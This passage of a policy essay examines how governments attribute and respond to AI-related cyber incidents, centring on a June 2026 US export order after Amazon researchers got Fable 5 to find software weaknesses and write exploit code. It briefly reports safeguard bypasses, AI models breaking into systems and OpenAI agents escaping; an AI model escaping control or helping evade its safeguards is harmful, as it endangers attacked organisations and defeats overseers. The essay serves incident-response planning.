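Investigators usually trace an attack from the victim's records to the accounts and servers that the attacker used. They then ask the cloud provider or developer who was using them at the time. A developer can also search its records for requests that match the attack. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on private computers, no developer has such records, and investigators may have to judge from the speed and style of the attack whether a model was involved. Testers who have watched many models attack simulated networks could help, though they could easily be wrong.

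Officials may also have to judge whether AI is behind a security incident, which Egan and colleagues warn will often be unclear. Suppose serious outages hit a software company, a bank, a phone maker, an intelligence agency and an air traffic control system within one week. People would ask whether an AI was attacking the country, and officials would have to answer before engineers had found the causes.

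Even if nobody had attacked, AI might have contributed indirectly, because companies already use models such as Mythos to find flaws in their own software, and a hurried repair can break a system. Officials who asked only whether an AI had attacked would miss this risk, which will grow if models find flaws faster than people can safely repair them.

Five serious outages in a week would look suspicious, but they could be a coincidence. If unrelated outages of this size happened once a week on average, five or more would fall in the same week about 0.4% of the time, or roughly once every five years. If such outages were normally much rarer, coincidence would be a poor explanation. A government that had counted outages before the emergency could make this calculation with real figures.

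Officials could examine the government's own systems directly but would depend on the companies for much of what they knew about other systems. Companies can be wrong about their own failures. After Chinese hackers got into US government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, Microsoft published a mistaken explanation of the cause, as Egan and colleagues recount. A review board of officials and industry experts investigated and published its own findings in April 2024, almost a year after the breach. A review like this is useful for preventing the next attack but too slow to help during an emergency.

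### The evidence behind the June export order

In June 2026, the US government had its best opportunity to test a disputed danger. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

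The government learned of the problem almost by accident. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

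The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

The order was based on Amazon's report. The researchers had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. The danger depended on whether an attacker could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses, and that all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*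 also found it odd that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

A skilled person with Amazon's report and ordinary access to other companies' models could probably have made this comparison within a day, about as long as the administration spent in talks with Anthropic. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, cyber director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides among the officials who took part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told them the problem was narrow. The officials believed Amazon's findings were "proof" enough of a threat to national security, according to IAPP's summary of Politico's reporting.

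None of these accounts mentions a government test of the bypass before the order, yet the government had people who knew the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government and AISI had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The Commerce Department's testing centre held technical meetings in Washington after the order. It eventually tested both the old safeguards and an improved version and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

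Officials had reasons to act quickly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, as saying the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A minor bypass can be a sign that somebody will soon find a worse one. A government can restore a withdrawn model, but it cannot undo an attack on a bank. The administration also distrusted Anthropic. After officials approved a list of organisations with access to Mythos, the company expanded it. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

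Critics thought the decision was erratic because the government lacked expertise. Saif Khan, a technology adviser to the Biden administration, said in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), "There's been no preparatory work, no hiring of experts." The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed to cuts at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), one of the three agencies responsible for setting up the new model-testing system. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the lack of any formal test or agreed threshold for danger.

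Missing expertise is only part of the explanation, since the government had specialists at both the testing centre and the NSA. Officials appear to have decided without waiting for the centre, and the NSA had wanted controls anyway. The Pentagon was also in a long dispute with Anthropic, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Bessent and Cairncross were clashing over the response. More testers would have made little difference unless officials had been required to consult them.

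A threshold agreed in advance would have given officials a reason to ask. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. It would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. Government testers should help write the scale, because developers benefit from a scale that rarely justifies withdrawing a model.

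### Legal powers to act

The administration used export law because Congress had not passed a law for withdrawing dangerous AI models. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts more doubt on it, because foreigners who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions but never the model itself. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June.

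The order was also badly matched to its purpose. It took a public model away from Americans and Mythos 5 away from the partners using it to defend their systems. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been best able to repair the safeguards.

Egan and colleagues describe gaps in other American powers. The president can activate more than 130 existing powers by declaring a national emergency, but the most commonly used one applies only to threats that come largely from abroad. CISA can order civilian agencies to protect their computers, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a flawed remote-access program. It cannot give such orders to the military or most private companies.

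Egan and colleagues propose that a group of agencies prepare a guide to these powers, listing which ones apply to each kind of danger and who must approve their use. With such a guide, officials might have found a narrower option than the June order, such as asking Anthropic to block one kind of request while the testing centre examined it.

### Stopping a model and declaring the emergency over

Developers can stop a model on their own servers faster than a government can order them to. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour is a great improvement on four days of hacking, but that hour begins only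 when the monitor detects the activity.

A government that wanted to confirm the pause would have had to inspect the company's computing records. A data centre's electricity use might show that a large training run had stopped, but not whether the new monitoring worked. Testers would have had to try to evade the monitoring themselves to find that out.

Some members of Congress want an "AI Kill Switch" law. Such a law could require every large developer to build a way to halt its models quickly, and let officials order developers to use it. The law would not help against an open-weight model running on a criminal's computers. To stop that model, responders have to find the computers, disconnect them and close the accounts the model is using. They need help from cloud providers, internet companies and often foreign governments to do this.

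An emergency is over when the harm has stopped, the repair holds, and responders have found the victims and replaced any stolen credentials. Anthropic announced three break-ins and then discovered a fourth weeks later, which shows how easily an organisation can close a case too early.

The June order ended in stages. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised earlier access for government testers, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. As Anthropic pointed out, governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, so they also had no standard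 for when to lift an order.

### Plans and exercises

American agencies had practised before any of this happened. In June 2024 CISA ran a simulated AI incident with the FBI, the NSA and companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, while officials from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. CISA held a second exercise that September, and the two led to a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies could share information with the agency about attacks involving AI.

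In November 2025, Egan and colleagues proposed regular exercises with developers and non-profits, and asked the government to involve AI companies in updating its instructions for responding to cyberattacks. They also proposed talks with China on handling AI incidents. For comparison, they cited an agreement on help after nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union both signed after Chernobyl.

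Their most ambitious proposal is an AI Security Review Board that would investigate incidents and could legally compel companies to provide evidence. The board that examined the Microsoft breach had no such power. Its members worked part-time, and it completed only three major investigations. During its last investigation, into Chinese attacks on telephone networks, companies became reluctant to share information. The Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. A board with stronger powers could have established when OpenAI first had evidence of its agents' escape, and whether the company could have warned Hugging Face sooner.

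AISI has run crisis exercises in Britain too, but Beaumont gives no details of the problems they exposed, so it is hard to judge how well prepared the participants are. The new National Agentic Security Unit will need to rehearse with them, since it did not exist during those exercises.

Most countries seem to have done less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed the preparations of 24 countries using information published by the end of August. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents and cross-border exercises. It would have missed secret plans, but those would be of limited use to hospitals, banks and developers that had never seen them.

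The events of June would make a good exercise. Officials could receive a report of a bypass on a Thursday afternoon, along with a conflicting account from the developer, and have to recommend a measure by Friday evening. Observers could see whether anyone thought to test the claim and how long it took.

### Whether cyber agencies and developers are enough

Some people doubt that governments need specialist AI responders. A cyber agency already investigates attacks, warns potential victims and helps them recover, and the developer knows its model better than any official. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure, because somebody will eventually find their weaknesses with or without AI.

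The break-ins support much of this view. None of the responses depended on a government testing laboratory. Hugging Face caught and contained the intruder itself, and PyPI removed the malicious package through its ordinary security. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models got in by basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, that every organisation should already guard against.

However, these developers were willing to help once they understood what had happened. The arrangement would work less well if a developer hid an accident, or if it disputed, as Anthropic did in June, that its model was dangerous. A cyber agency can judge such a dispute only if it employs people who know how to test models. If an attack uses an open-weight model, there may be no developer able to intervene. Cyber agencies also know little about biology, so they would need help if someone had used a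 model to help make a pathogen.

A country can reasonably leave most repairs to companies and most coordination to its cyber agency, but it still needs a few people who can test a disputed claim as soon as it arrives, day or night. Keeping two testers on duty at all hours takes 336 hours of work a week, or ten people if each works about 34 hours a week after holidays and training. Their cost would be modest, at about $3.5 million a year, based on the $350,000 per person that the Institute for Progress allows for the American centre. During quiet shifts, they could run ordinary tests to stay in practice.
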